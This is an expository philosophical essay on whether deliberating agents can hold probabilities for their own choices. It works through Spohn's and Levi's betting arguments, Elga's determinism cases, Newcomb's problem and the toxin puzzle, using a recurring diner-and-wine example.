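Suzie has no influence over what happened in 10 million BC, so a causal decision theorist uses the same credence *p* in P to assess both bets. The expected value of Bet 1 is 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1, and that of Bet 2 is *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10. Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever *p* is. Yet Suzie knows that if she takes Bet 1, then P is false and she will lose $1, and that if she takes Bet 2, then P is true and she will win $1. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes Bet 2, and Ahmed thinks this is obviously right. A bookmaker who knew that Suzie followed causal decision theory could win a dollar from her every time they played.

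Causal decision theorists have a reason not to cross out the two outcomes that cannot happen. On the philosopher David Lewis's influential account, we work out what would happen if Suzie took the other bet by considering a possible world with the same past, where a tiny violation of the actual laws, such as one extra neuron firing, makes her take it. Suzie can win $10 only in a world like that. So taking Bet 1 amounts to betting that someone will break the laws of nature, which she is certain will not happen.

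Suzie is certain that P is true if and only if she takes Bet 2, so her credence in P has to equal her credence that she will take Bet 2. If the strong thesis is true, she can have no credence in P while she is choosing, even though P is about the state of the world ten million years before Christ. Lacking that credence doesn't help her choose, since Bet 1 pays more whether P is true or false, and this holds with or without a credence in P.

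Giving up determinism doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose Suzie thinks that some claim about the past, Q, is 20% likely to be true if she takes the first of two new bets and 80% likely if she takes the second. The first pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while the second pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. The first bet is again better whether or not Q is true, but she expects to lose an average of 20 cents by taking it and to gain an average of 20 cents by taking the second.

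### Trying to hold both the past and the laws fixed

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that the trouble affects a wide range of theories. He describes two choices facing someone whose credence in a deterministic theory of physics, D, is above one half. In each, she either raises her hand or keeps it down.

In "Betting on the laws", an agent endorses D by raising her hand and denies D by keeping it down. She cares only about being right, so it seems obvious that she should raise it.

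In "Newcomb on the past", H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she now raises her hand. She gets a large prize if H is true and a small bonus for keeping her hand down. The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which someone can take either a closed box alone or the box and $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the box only if it predicted that the person would take the box alone. Causal decision theorists take both, because their choice can't affect whether the million is there. For the same reason, they would keep their hands down in the 1900 case.

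Elga considers every theory on which an act's value is the expected value of the outcome on the supposition that the agent does it, which includes evidential decision theory and most versions of causal decision theory. Let *r* stand for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and *k* for her probabilities on the supposition that she keeps it down. Raising her hand for D requires *r*(D) to be greater than *k*(not-D). Keeping it down in the other case, however small the bonus, requires *k*(H) to be at least *r*(H). If she raises her hand and D is true, then H is true. If she keeps it down and H is true, then D is false. So:

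*r*(D) ≤ *r*(H) ≤ *k*(H) ≤ *k*(not-D) < *r*(D)

Nothing can be smaller than itself, so no such theory gives both answers.

Several causal decision theorists blame the standard account of counterfactuals. Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, object that it makes the laws too fragile, since it implies that they would have been different if anyone had acted differently. They suggest either adding impossible worlds to the account or redescribing the problem cases. McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory context and determinism*, also thinks that causal decision theory itself is not mainly at fault. Boris Kment's *Decision, causality, and predetermination* proposes a larger change, in which the agent assesses each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts that her decision doesn't affect. On that assumption Bet 1 loses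 Suzie a dollar and Bet 2 wins her one, so she takes Bet 2.

Sandgren and Williamson make a similar proposal, which leaves out combinations of acts and circumstances that the laws exclude. They hoped to keep the advice to take both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem, but Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that they can. This might be difficult because, if the laws guarantee that the predictor is right, the only outcomes left are $1 million for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

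Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, objects that Elga uses the same *r* and *k* in both cases. When the agent learns what the prizes are, she may become more confident that she will do one of the acts. Because she regards the laws as an excellent predictor of her acts, her credence in H may change too. She could then start the two calculations with different credences, and the chain of inequalities would no longer hold. This reply requires the agent to have credences about her acts that change as she deliberates, so nobody who accepts the strong thesis can use it.

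Elga also proves that a difficulty arises within a single choice, and Fusco's objection doesn't by itself remove it. Suppose the agent's credence in D is 0.9, and she tries to keep her credences in both D and H fixed while she compares her acts. On the supposition that she raises her hand, D still has probability 0.9, so H has at least 0.9. On the supposition that she keeps it down, H must still have at least 0.9, but then D is false with at least that probability, so D has at most 0.1. She can keep both credences fixed only if her credence in D is no more than one half. *Decision-making under determinism* explains that the past and deterministic laws together settle what she will do, so she cannot hold both fixed while varying her choice. A determinist who compares two acts therefore has to let either the past or the laws vary with them, even though she believes she can influence neither.

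## The betting arguments of Spohn and Levi

While the arguments about foreknowledge and determinism mostly concern the weak thesis, the best-known arguments for the strong thesis come from betting. If the diner's credence of 0.7 in ordering red wine is a betting rate, then at a price of 70 she should be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 100 if she orders red. Spohn and Levi argue that nobody treats bets on her own acts this way while she is still choosing.

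For simplicity, suppose the only wines are red and white, the diner values red at 10 and white at 6, and prices and prizes are in the same units.

### Why the odds don't matter

Spohn argues that the odds make no difference to whether someone accepts a bet on her own act. She accepts if the gain would make that act her favourite and otherwise refuses. Rabinowicz illustrates this with an act that is worse than its alternative by 4, as white is for the diner. A bet on white makes white her best choice only if its net gain, the prize minus the price, is more than 4. If the bet costs 10 and pays 15, the gain of 5 makes white worth 11, so she accepts. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to prize, but the gain of 2 makes white worth only 8, so she refuses and has red.

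A betting rate has to stay the same when the stakes change, but the rate at which the diner will bet on white doesn't. She would pay 90 for a bet on white that pays 100, but she wouldn't pay 1 for one that pays 4. Someone who bet on a credence of 0.5 in white would refuse the first bet and accept the second. So the diner has no betting rate for white and, if credences are betting rates, no credence in it either. Rabinowicz notes that the argument doesn't exclude a rate of exactly 1. Refuting a given rate requires a bet that she accepts although its price is too high for that rate. For a rate of 1, the bet would have to cost more than it pays, and nobody can gain from such a bet.

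The argument also assumes that the diner will have white if she bets on it. Spohn requires an act to be under the agent's complete control, though only within the model of her decision. Walking somewhere counts as an act if the model ignores whatever might stop the walker, but not if it includes every step, because the walker could then assign probabilities to arriving, given how the earlier steps went.

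Rabinowicz objects that control isn't enough. The diner can be sure of getting whatever she orders and still doubt that she will order white after betting on it, because betting on white isn't the same as deciding to have it. Suppose she pays 10 for the bet that pays 15 and then orders red out of habit. She has wine worth 10 but has lost the 10 she bet, which leaves her with 0. If she is only 60% sure that she would go through with white, taking the bet has an expected value of 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.6. She does better to refuse the bet and have red, which is worth 10.

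She would have no such doubt if she were certain of her own rationality. But then, with no bet on offer, she could work out that she will certainly order red, and the weak thesis forbids that certainty. Anyone who accepts the strong thesis must also accept the weak one, so it is awkward for Spohn to need the assumption that she is certain of her rationality.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) point out in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* that he can do without it if the gain is large enough. If the bet costs 10 and pays 110, white with the bet is worth 106, and a 60% chance of that is worth 63.6. The diner's doubts affect which bets she accepts, but her decision depends on the size of the gain as well as the ratio of price to prize.

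### Whether offering a bet changes the credence

Rabinowicz also gives a version of the argument that doesn't involve certainty. Suppose the diner's credence in white is 0.1 before anyone mentions betting. Someone then offers her the bet that costs 10 and pays 15. She thinks she would be 95% likely to have white if she took it, which makes it worth taking, so she expects to take it. If she is 90% confident that she will, and her credence in white would be 0.1 if she refused, her overall credence in white is now about 0.87. A betting rate is a disposition to accept certain bets if someone offers them, and she should have that disposition whether or not anyone does, so it can't be the same thing as a credence that changes when the offer arrives.

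Rabinowicz objects that this argument also applies to later acts. If someone offers the diner the bet in the morning, she has the same reason to expect that she will have white in the evening, so by this argument she can't have a credence about the evening either. Hájek makes the same complaint about Spohn's original argument, which doesn't mention deliberation.

The problem also arises in the probability calculus. Just as a credence in lamb committed the diner to a credence in red, a credence in white tonight commits her to a credence that she will accept the bet this morning. If her credence in white is 0.9 conditional on accepting, 0.1 conditional on refusing, and 0.34 overall, then her credence that she will accept must be 0.3. The strong thesis forbids that credence, so she has to give up her overall credence in white.

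In 1977 Spohn considered the remark that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, and denied that it expresses a probability for an act. He took it to mean that he is unlikely to be in a situation where wearing shorts would be best, such as a day above 20 degrees or one when someone offers him 1,000 marks to do it. This reading works only if he is sure he will do whatever turns out to be best. It also doesn't help with a diner who might know exactly what tonight's choice will be like and still not know which wine she will order. Rabinowicz reports that by 1999 Spohn allowed probabilities for an agent's future acts but not for her present ones.

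Anyone who takes that position needs a bet that doesn't influence future acts. Rabinowicz suggests one that the diner will forget as soon as she accepts it, and that pays out only after dinner. It can't tempt her towards white, because she won't remember it when she orders. If she thinks white 30% likely, she will pay up to 30 for a forgotten bet with a prize of 100, so her betting rate matches her credence again. But if forgetting is allowed, the betting argument for the strong thesis seems to fail for present acts too. The diner could bet on the wine she is now choosing, forget the bet, and choose as she would have anyway.

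The defender can reply that in this case the diner has no time to forget the bet, because she is making both choices at once. Forgotten bets are far-fetched, but so is the ordinary method, which needs a bookmaker with no inside information or hidden motives. On this view, an idealisation is acceptable as long as what it describes is logically possible. That allows the diner to forget a bet before a later choice, but not before a simultaneous one.

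This reply protects the strong thesis only for the moment of choice. If the diner spends ten minutes over the wine list, she could place a bet in the first minute and forget it a minute later, with most of her deliberating still to do. A defender could say that the order is still a future act at that point, but then the diner can have a credence about it while she deliberates, which the strong thesis denies.

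### From two options to four

If the diner really does choose the wine and the bet at the same time, it seems natural to treat them as a single choice, as Levi does. He considers a bet on the option that the agent prefers, which in this case is red. Suppose that the bet costs 5 and pays 5, so that at best she gets her money back. Her two options have now become four:

| | **Has red** | **Has white** |
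|---|---|---|
| **Takes the bet** | 10 − 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| **Refuses the bet** | 10 | 6 |

Betting and having red is as good as anything else she can do, so she is willing to pay the whole prize for the bet. She would prefer to take it at a lower price and would refuse it at a higher one. Her betting rate for red is therefore 1. If credences are betting rates, her credence that she will have red is 1 and her credence in white is 0. Levi adds that she will pay exactly the prize, not a tiny amount less. He concludes that she is committed to absolute certainty, not just a probability of 1.

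Levi finds the betting rate by asking how much she would pay for a bet, but the rate should also be the lowest price at which she would sell it. The two prices are equal when the prize is small. If the prize is 3, she won't sell a bet on red for less than 3, because she would lose money if she had red and be even worse off if she switched to white. If the prize is 20, she could sell the bet for 5, have white and keep the money, which is worth 11 in total. She would also buy the same bet for 5 and have red. She is willing both to buy and to sell at any price from 4 to 20. As Rabinowicz and Eriksson say, someone who controls the outcome has too many fair bets.

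Spohn's and Levi's arguments fit together here. Spohn's examples need fairly large prizes, since no bet with a prize of 4 or less can make white the better choice. With prizes that small, the diner will refuse every bet on white that costs anything, so her rate for white is 0 and her rate for red is 1. With large prizes she has no single rate, so no prize size gives her a rate of 0.7 for red.

Rabinowicz objects that the diner's willingness to bet and have red doesn't show that she is willing to bet. Suppose she is 90% sure that she would have red after taking the bet. Considered by itself, a bet that costs 5 and pays 5 if she has red gains her nothing if she does and loses her 5 if she doesn't. Its expected value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, so she should refuse it. He compares her to a motorist behind a slow vehicle who would like to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but who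 shouldn't accelerate if he isn't sure that he will swerve.

According to Levi, this doubt has no place in his example, because betting and having red is one of the diner's options, and an agent has to be sure that she will carry out whichever option she chooses. If considering the bet "on its own" means supposing that she has no control over which wine she has, then she may well be 90% sure of red, and Levi has no objection to her betting accordingly. But then she isn't deliberating, so deliberation isn't crowding out her prediction.

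This answers only one of the doubts she might have. Control guarantees that she will carry out the combination she chooses, but it doesn't settle which one she will choose, which is what her act credence is about. She is willing to pay 5 for the bet only as part of a plan that includes having red. The price therefore reflects how she would bet if she had settled on red, not how likely she thought red was while she was undecided.

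In Rabinowicz's example of a tie, the agent values red and white wine equally, at 10, and may bet on red or on white, but not both. Each bet costs 5 and pays 5, so betting on either wine and then having it is worth 10. By Levi's method, her betting rate is 1 for each wine, which would give her two credences that add up to 2. Levi agrees that this would be absurd. He says that no rational agent would pay the full prize for both bets, and that only her rate for "red or white" has to be 1. But Rabinowicz allows her only one bet, and she would pay the full prize for whichever one matched the wine she chose. Rabinowicz remarks that, if the method were sound, the tie alone would establish the strong thesis, without the weak one. The tie is also a good reason to doubt that the method measures credences.

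### Principles that exclude nothing

Levi builds his vacuity argument on the collapse of the diner's betting rates. If she is certain that she won't have white, then white isn't a serious possibility for her. According to his version of the weak thesis, white is therefore not one of her options, which leaves only red. She should be able to use the principles of rational choice to reject white, but she can't, because it is already not an option.

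Adding more drinks to the list doesn't help. Suppose the list also includes water, which the diner values at 10, the same as red. She will pay the full prize for a bet that pays out if she has either red or water, so she is again certain that she won't have white. Both remaining options are admissible. Her available options and her admissible options are therefore the same in every choice.

Levi accepts that this isn't a contradiction, because people sometimes do have only one option. But he thinks we use principles of choice to police ourselves, so they must sometimes rule out something we could have done. He calls the alternative "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". To avoid it, he gives up act credences and keeps the weak thesis.

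Hájek objects first that the principles can matter even when they exclude nothing. If the diner finds red and white equally good, both are admissible, but she still has a real choice to make. She might toss a fair coin, and then her credence in each wine should be 1/2. Levi could reply that he only needs the principles to exclude something in some choices, which is compatible with ties in others. The coin isn't a clear counterexample, because once she has decided to follow it, the wine depends on the coin and not on a further choice. But Hájek is right that ties limit the conclusion. When every option is admissible, the vacuity argument gives the diner no reason to do without act credences.

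He also doubts that she must be certain of choosing rationally. Her rationality is a contingent fact, and her evidence will rarely remove every doubt about it. She may know that she sometimes orders white out of habit when she would enjoy red more. Even if she is certain that she is rational now, she may not be rational when the waiter arrives, or she may not choose at all. But Levi derives this certainty from the claim that credences are betting rates, so anyone who accepts that claim and the rest of his argument must accept the certainty too. The objection works better as a reason to reject the claim, since it makes the diner certain of something that her evidence doesn't support.

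The objection about time seems to be the strongest. Levi's calculation starts with a diner who already knows that red is worth 10 to her and white 6. When she opens the wine list, she may be certain that she will choose the better wine without knowing which one that is. White is still a serious possibility, and she can't tell which bet is worth the full price. Levi could say that an ideally rational agent would see at once which wine is better. But then she wouldn't deliberate, and Hájek suggests changing the slogan to "rationality crowds out deliberation". At most, Levi's argument applies after she has finished comparing the wines and before she has chosen one, and much of what people call deliberation happens earlier.

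The remaining objection concerns the word "available". It would normally mean that the diner is able to have the wine, and she is able to order white even when she is certain that she won't. So white can be inadmissible and have a credence of 0 and still be available. In Levi's sense of the word, white is unavailable, and the principles exclude none of her available options. But they still have a use, because she can apply them to confirm that red is better than the white she could have ordered. The same disagreement about what makes an option open arose over the official and the bribe. If it is enough that the diner would have white if she chose to, her credence of 0 doesn't imply that she has only one option, as Levi's vacuity argument requires.

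Hájek also asks how losing a credence at the start of deliberation and getting one back at the end fits with Levi's pragmatism, on which a person should change her view only when doing so serves the goals of her inquiry. Levi could say that the diner gives up her credence so that her principles have something to exclude. But this is a reason to give it up only if keeping it would leave them with nothing to exclude, so the reply depends on the collapse argument.

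### A million dollars for falling asleep

Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. But if he had a bet that paid him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would be much less confident. He imagines lying awake at five in the morning, telling himself to hurry up and sleep. The price he would pay for the bet is therefore a poor guide to the credence he had before. Falling asleep isn't an option he can simply take, and he isn't deliberating about it. The bet fails to measure his credence because it affects what he is betting on, and bets on the diner's wine fail for the same reason.

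Rabinowicz and Eriksson call this the problem of interference. Ramsey noticed it in 1926, when he compared a bet to a charge that alters the electric field it is introduced to measure. A bet can affect whether the proposition is true, as in Hájek's case. The chance to bet can also be evidence about the proposition, for example when a stranger seems suspiciously keen to offer good odds.

Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013) argue in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* that a person's betting on A is guided by her credence that A would be true if she bet on it, given that she has the opportunity to bet, and not by her credence in A. These two credences can be very different. In the example above, the diner's credence in white was 0.1 before anyone offered her a bet, but she was 95% confident that she would have white if she accepted the bet that cost 10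 and paid 15. Her willingness to accept it depends on the 95% and on how much less she would enjoy white, not on the 0.1.

Richard Jeffrey held that betting rates only measure credences and aren't identical with them. They could then be reliable within limits, as a thermometer is. If bets went wrong only for sleep and for one's own acts, the limits would be easy to state. But a bookmaker might have inside information about almost anything, so Rabinowicz and Eriksson doubt that bets are reliable for any range of propositions.

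They also consider the idea that the diner has a disposition to bet at 0.7 but loses it whenever someone tests it, like a live wire with a circuit-breaker that cuts the current as soon as anything touches the wire. They find the idea attractive, but strange as an account of credences in general, because the circuit-breaker would have to operate nearly every time. Another proposal imagines an exact copy of the diner in a different possible world, who bets on what happens in this one. Her bets can't affect the diner's choice, but the offer of a bet could still give the copy information. Also, the only way to tell whether such an imaginary bet has been set up correctly is to have some prior idea of the credence it should match.

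In 2002 Rabinowicz had himself tried to design a bet that would not affect the diner's choice. She promises to buy or sell a bet on red at a stated price, whichever the bookmaker demands, and she has no idea which he will demand. Rabinowicz assumes that she therefore judges the promise by the less favourable case. Suppose the prize is 100 and her credence in red is 0.7. At a price of 60, buying is worth 10 to her and selling is worth −10, so she refuses. At 80, buying is worth −10, so she refuses. At 70 both are worth 0, so she accepts, and the price she accepts reveals her credence.

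Rabinowicz says that this promise gives her no extra motive to choose either wine, but she seems to have one under the rule he uses. If she accepted at 70 and chooses red, the worst case is that she was the seller and loses 30. If she chooses white, the worst case is that she was the buyer and loses 70. Someone who guards against the worst case has a reason to choose red. With a prize of 1 the difference would be only 0.4, too little to outweigh her preference between the wines, so the method might still work for very small bets. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so ignorant of what a bookmaker will demand, and he doesn't think the method is a promising way to find out anyone's credences.

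Levi's answer to all this is that he was assuming that credences are betting rates. He even says that any betting rate the diner has while choosing doesn't reveal how likely she thinks she is to have red. Hájek adds that Levi himself doesn't always treat credences as betting rates. According to a well-known argument, a bookmaker can exploit people who don't revise their credences by the standard rule, by offering them a series of bets that they consider fair one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Levi replied in 1988 that such people would see the loss coming and refuse some of the bets, and so turn down bets their credences make fair.

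The betting arguments establish that the diner has no betting rate of 0.7 for red while she is choosing. Rabinowicz accepts this, but he concludes that credences aren't always betting rates, not that she has no credence. In their later paper, Rabinowicz and Eriksson suggest understanding beliefs by two functions, tracking the truth and guiding behaviour, and betting is only one kind of behaviour. On that view the diner's 0.7 can be a credence because it reflects what she knows about her own habits, even if no bet could reveal it. Levi would still call it useless to her while she is deciding.

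## Whether probabilities for one's own acts have any use

Spohn thought that act credences were useless, and that this was reason enough to leave them out of decision theory, whatever one makes of the bets. He argued in 1977 that a person deciding what to do needs to know only how much she likes each option, which depends on what she believes it would lead to and how much she would like the results. She then takes the option she likes most, "be its probability as it may". If the diner likes red better than white, she has red, whether she had thought she was 70% or 7% likely to.

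Spohn argues that a decision model should represent the beliefs and desires that show in a person's choices and preferences. Her credences about her own acts don't show there, so his principle is that an adequate model should contain no probabilities for acts, and no other probabilities that imply them. He told Rabinowicz that this argument, rather than the one about bets, makes the strong thesis so plausible.

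Hájek objects that even if act credences were useless in choosing, the diner could still have them. He borrows a comparison from Edward Elliott. In Savage's model, a utility for the kitchen serving lamb is of no use to the diner, because she can't affect what it serves, but she may still hope for lamb. Hájek thinks credences are mainly for recording uncertainty, and they also support inferences. A diner who thinks she will probably have red can infer that she will probably have a headache tomorrow.

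Rabinowicz suggests that probabilities for one's own acts can be useful within deliberation. Someone choosing from sixty wines who knows she hardly ever orders a sweet one can spend her time on the others. Spohn replied that this mistakes decision theory for a theory of how people deliberate. His reply protects the principle about models, but it weakens the step from that principle to the strong thesis, which is about people who are deliberating. If decision models don't describe deliberation, the absence of act credences from them is no evidence that deliberators have none. Some theories that do describe deliberation treat it as a gradual revision of act credences.

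### Probabilities given an act

Spohn's principle holds in Savage's theory, but Jeffrey's seems to violate it, because the ratio that defines the probability of lamb given red contains the diner's credence in red. Rabinowicz and Hájek would let her have the conditional probability without defining it by the ratio. Hájek's reason applies to any proposition, not just acts. If someone has no probability for a proposition, the ratio gives no value for the probability of that proposition given itself, which should obviously be 1.

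The ratio definition of conditional probability can also fail for people who have credences about their own acts. A diner who is certain that she won't drink a glass of petrol can be just as certain that she would be ill if she did, but the ratio is zero divided by zero. Both those who accept act credences and those who reject them therefore have a reason to want conditional probabilities that don't depend on the ratio.

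Evidential decision theory uses the probabilities of outcomes given acts. But Rabinowicz shows that if the agent also has probabilities of acts given outcomes, the two sets together usually determine her probabilities for the acts themselves.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and which has the same structure as Elga's 1900 case, a woman takes either a closed box alone or that box and a second one containing $1,000. What the closed box contains depends on the predictor's earlier forecast of her choice:

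| | **Forecast: one box** | **Forecast: both boxes** |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the forecast is right with probability 0.9 whichever choice she makes. On evidential decision theory, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, so she should take one. Causal decision theorists still take both, because that pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast was.

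Now add that her choice matches the forecast with probability 0.9 whichever forecast the predictor made. Let *p* be her credence that she will take one box and *q* her credence that the predictor forecast this. The probability calculus gives two equations:

*p* = 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)

*q* = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)

These simplify to *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*q* and *q* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Substituting the second into the first gives *p* = 0.18 + 0.64*p*, so *p* = 0.5. Her four conditional probabilities therefore commit her to thinking that she is as likely to take one box as both, even though none of them looks like a forecast of what she will do.

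The result seems strange because the two kinds of accuracy sound like the same fact. Suppose 1,000 people have faced the boxes, 700 took one and 300 took both, and the predictor was right about 90% of each group. The predictor forecast one box for 630 of the one-boxers and 30 of the two-boxers, so 630 of the 660 people with that forecast, or 95%, matched it. Of the 340 people with the other forecast, only 270, or 79%, matched it. Both forecasts would be matched 90% of the time only if there were as many one-boxers as two-boxers. So someone who knows only that the predictor is right about 90% of each group can have any credence about her own choice, or none.

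Levi takes the predictor's record to consist of probabilities of choices given forecasts. An evidential theorist needs the probabilities of forecasts given choices. To derive these from the record, she needs unconditional probabilities for the forecasts, which together with the record determine probabilities for her own acts. Levi holds that a deliberating agent should have no such probabilities. He concludes that these cases "are not proper decision problems" and so can't show that causal decision theory conflicts with its rivals.

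Levi's argument is sound for a woman who learns only how often choices match forecasts. It fails if she learns instead that the predictor is right about 90% of those who take one box and 90% of those who take both. Evidential decision theory can then compare $900,000 for one box with $101,000 for both without using her credence about which she will choose. The argument for taking both doesn't use that credence either, since taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is, so the two theories still disagree.

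Jeffrey eventually denied that people facing Newcomb's problem choose freely, because they know so much about how their acts correlate with the state of the world. Joyce replies that the chooser's beliefs about her own act are so close to its causes that she can create evidence that outweighs those correlations.

### What causal decision theory needs

The argument for taking both boxes gets by without a credence about the forecast because taking both is better either way. Most choices are not like that. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the general rule as

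*U*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*K*) *u*(*A*, *K*)

Each *K* is a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. *P*(*K*) is her credence in *K*, and *u*(*A*, *K*) is how good the result of act *A* would be if *K* were true. Because the probabilities in the rule are unconditional, Hájek argues that causal decision theory needs act credences as well. If the dependency hypotheses are correlated with her acts and she has no act credences, she can't have credences in those hypotheses either, and the sum is undefined.

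Much can depend on this, as a change to the story of the chef shows. Suppose the chef no longer waits for the orders, but guessed that morning which wine the diner would have and bought lamb or sole to suit it. Her credence in lamb is still 0.9 if she has red and 0.2 if she has white, but her choice no longer affects the menu. Let *q* be her overall credence in lamb. With the earlier utilities, causal decision theory gives red a value of 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) and white a value of 4*q* + 8(1 − *q*), so red is better if *q* is above one half.

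Her credence in lamb depends on how likely she thinks she is to have red. If she thinks this 70% likely, *q* is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69, so red is worth 7.52 and white 5.24. If she thinks it 20% likely, *q* is 0.34, so red is worth 4.72 and white 6.64. In each case the theory recommends the wine she expects to have. If she has no act credence, it recommends nothing. Evidential decision theory doesn't need an act credence, and it recommends red by 9.2 to 7.2.

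Joyce, answering Levi, denies that causal decision theory forces agents to predict their own acts. He is right about the rule itself, which uses only credences in dependency hypotheses. If the diner had seen a delivery of lamb, she could apply the rule without considering what she would order. But if her only evidence about the menu is that the chef was guessing her order, any credence that lamb is on the menu commits her to a credence about what she will order, so she can't apply the rule without predicting her own act.

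Joyce also holds that it is always a fallacy to argue from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". Liu and Price quote this as a point on which he and Levi agree. The chef case doesn't contradict it, because the diner's reason for having red wine is the lamb. But her credence that she will have red still affects what she should do, because it is her evidence that there is lamb. The chef case seems to be the clearest one against Spohn's claim that act credences play no role, at least for those who accept causal decision theory.

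### Putting the decision inside the model

Spohn could answer that the diner should not use the figures 0.9 and 0.2. On his approach, if her choice doesn't affect the menu, she should treat the two as probabilistically independent when choosing. For decades he applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem and defended taking both boxes. But in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that a causal decision theorist should take only one.

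Spohn represents decisions as diagrams in which arrows stand for causal influence. The ordinary diagram of Newcomb's problem has arrows from the forecast and the act to the money, but none between the forecast and the act. It favours taking both boxes. Spohn adds a separate element for the decision, by which he means the whole state of belief and desire that ends in a choice. If the predictor responded to that state, the state caused both the forecast and the act. Deciding on one box then makes it likely that the million is there, without any influence running backwards in time.

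Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle makes the idea easier to accept. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check her intention, and she needn't drink to get the money. If she leaves the decision until noon, she has no reason to drink, because the scanner has already given its reading. If she decides tonight to drink, her decision produces both the reading and the drinking, and the money easily outweighs the illness. Spohn concludes that she should decide tonight to drink, and he counts refusing to reconsider tomorrow as part of having decided.

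Ellery Eells had earlier placed the common cause one step further back, in something that causes both the forecast and the decision. On his view, once the chooser knows her own beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about the forecast, so she should take both boxes. Spohn illustrates the difference with a case in which smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Someone with the desire gains nothing by abstaining. If the desire itself causes the cancer, though, it would be better not to have the desire.

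Spohn admits that the woman in Newcomb's problem may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has made the forecast, so a decision she makes now can't have influenced it. He suggests that she was committed to one box all along without having thought about it, just as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the matter. But if she only discovers an old commitment by deliberating, then that commitment produced the million and her present thinking didn't, which is close to Eells's picture. Spohn's argument works better for the toxin puzzle, where she still has until midnight to form the intention. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* argues for one box in a different way, by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

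Act credences have little use even in the enlarged diagrams. Spohn compares what would follow from each of two decisions, and the comparison doesn't depend on how likely either decision is.

### What a missing credence costs

According to the strong thesis, the diner's morning credence of 0.7 in red vanishes when she starts to deliberate, and she has a credence again, of about 1, once she has decided. Hájek points out that neither change follows conditionalization, the standard rule that someone who learns E should replace each of her credences with her old credence conditional on E. The first change also breaks the weaker rule that credences should change only in response to evidence, since starting to deliberate doesn't by itself give her any. Anyone who accepts the weaker rule should therefore think that the diner must keep her credence.

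The thesis also conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, under which a person's credence now should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If the diner knows at noon that she will be deliberating at seven and will then have no credence in red, she has no later credences to average, so she would have to give up her noon credence of 0.7. Levi, who allows credences about one's later choices, would have to reject the principle for such cases.

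The strong thesis also conflicts with David Lewis's Principal Principle, which is roughly that someone who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to it. Hájek imagines learning, while deliberating, the chance that one will take a certain option. If the diner learned that her chance of having red was 0.7, Lewis's principle would require her to have a credence of 0.7, which the strong thesis forbids. A defender could reply that the news might change the chance, as a forecast changes what the rebellious Bob does, but if it doesn't, the conflict remains.

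Hájek also thinks people clearly can compare the likelihoods of their own options. The diner judges that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and more likely to have both than to drink petrol. The first comparison follows from logic, but the second is an opinion about herself. Or suppose someone has spent weeks deciding between jobs at two universities, and one dean raises the salary offer by $10,000. She would naturally think she is more likely to accept that job than she was yesterday, even though she is still deliberating.

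The gaps also spread to other credences, as in the cases of the worried wife and the twin. In another of Hájek's examples, he is choosing between pizza and Chinese food on a Tuesday and believes that he will choose the same way next Tuesday. If he can't have a credence about today's choice, he can't have one about next Tuesday's either, although he isn't deliberating about it yet. This is awkward for Levi's view that a person can predict her later choices as she would predict someone else's.

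Hájek observes that a person should obviously prefer a free ticket that pays $1 million if G is true to nothing at all, even if she has no probability for G and the ticket's expected utility is undefined. If G is the proposition that the diner's twin has red, the diner can take the free ticket without any credence in G, because she can't lose by it. If the ticket costs $10, she can still compare "buy it and have red" with her other plans, using the probability of her twin's choice given her own. So for an evidential theorist, the missing credence doesn't prevent a sensible choice. A causal theorist may need that credence, as in the case of the chef. On either theory, the diner still can't tell a friend how likely her twin is to have red.

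Some of Hájek's cases concern people who don't know who they are. Someone might know an agent's tastes and habits well and form a credence about what that agent will choose, then discover that she is the agent. On the strong thesis, she can no longer have that credence. Now suppose she knows that she is one of two agents and thinks each equally likely. She can't have credences about both their choices, and she has no reason to have one about either rather than the other, so she can have neither. If she is 99.9% sure that she is the first agent but is in fact the second, a credence about the second agent's choice violates a rule of rationality, though she had no way of knowing that the rule applied. To be safe, she would have to do without credences about the choices of anyone she might be.

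### Miss Marple in the garden

Liu and Price reply that gaps like these are ordinary, because changing one's mind takes time. In their example, until lunch Agatha Christie's Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something new, and now she is pacing the garden, working out what it means. A constable who reported that she was 75% confident would mislead his superior, and no other figure would be right either, because her old credence is out of date and she hasn't yet arrived at a new one.

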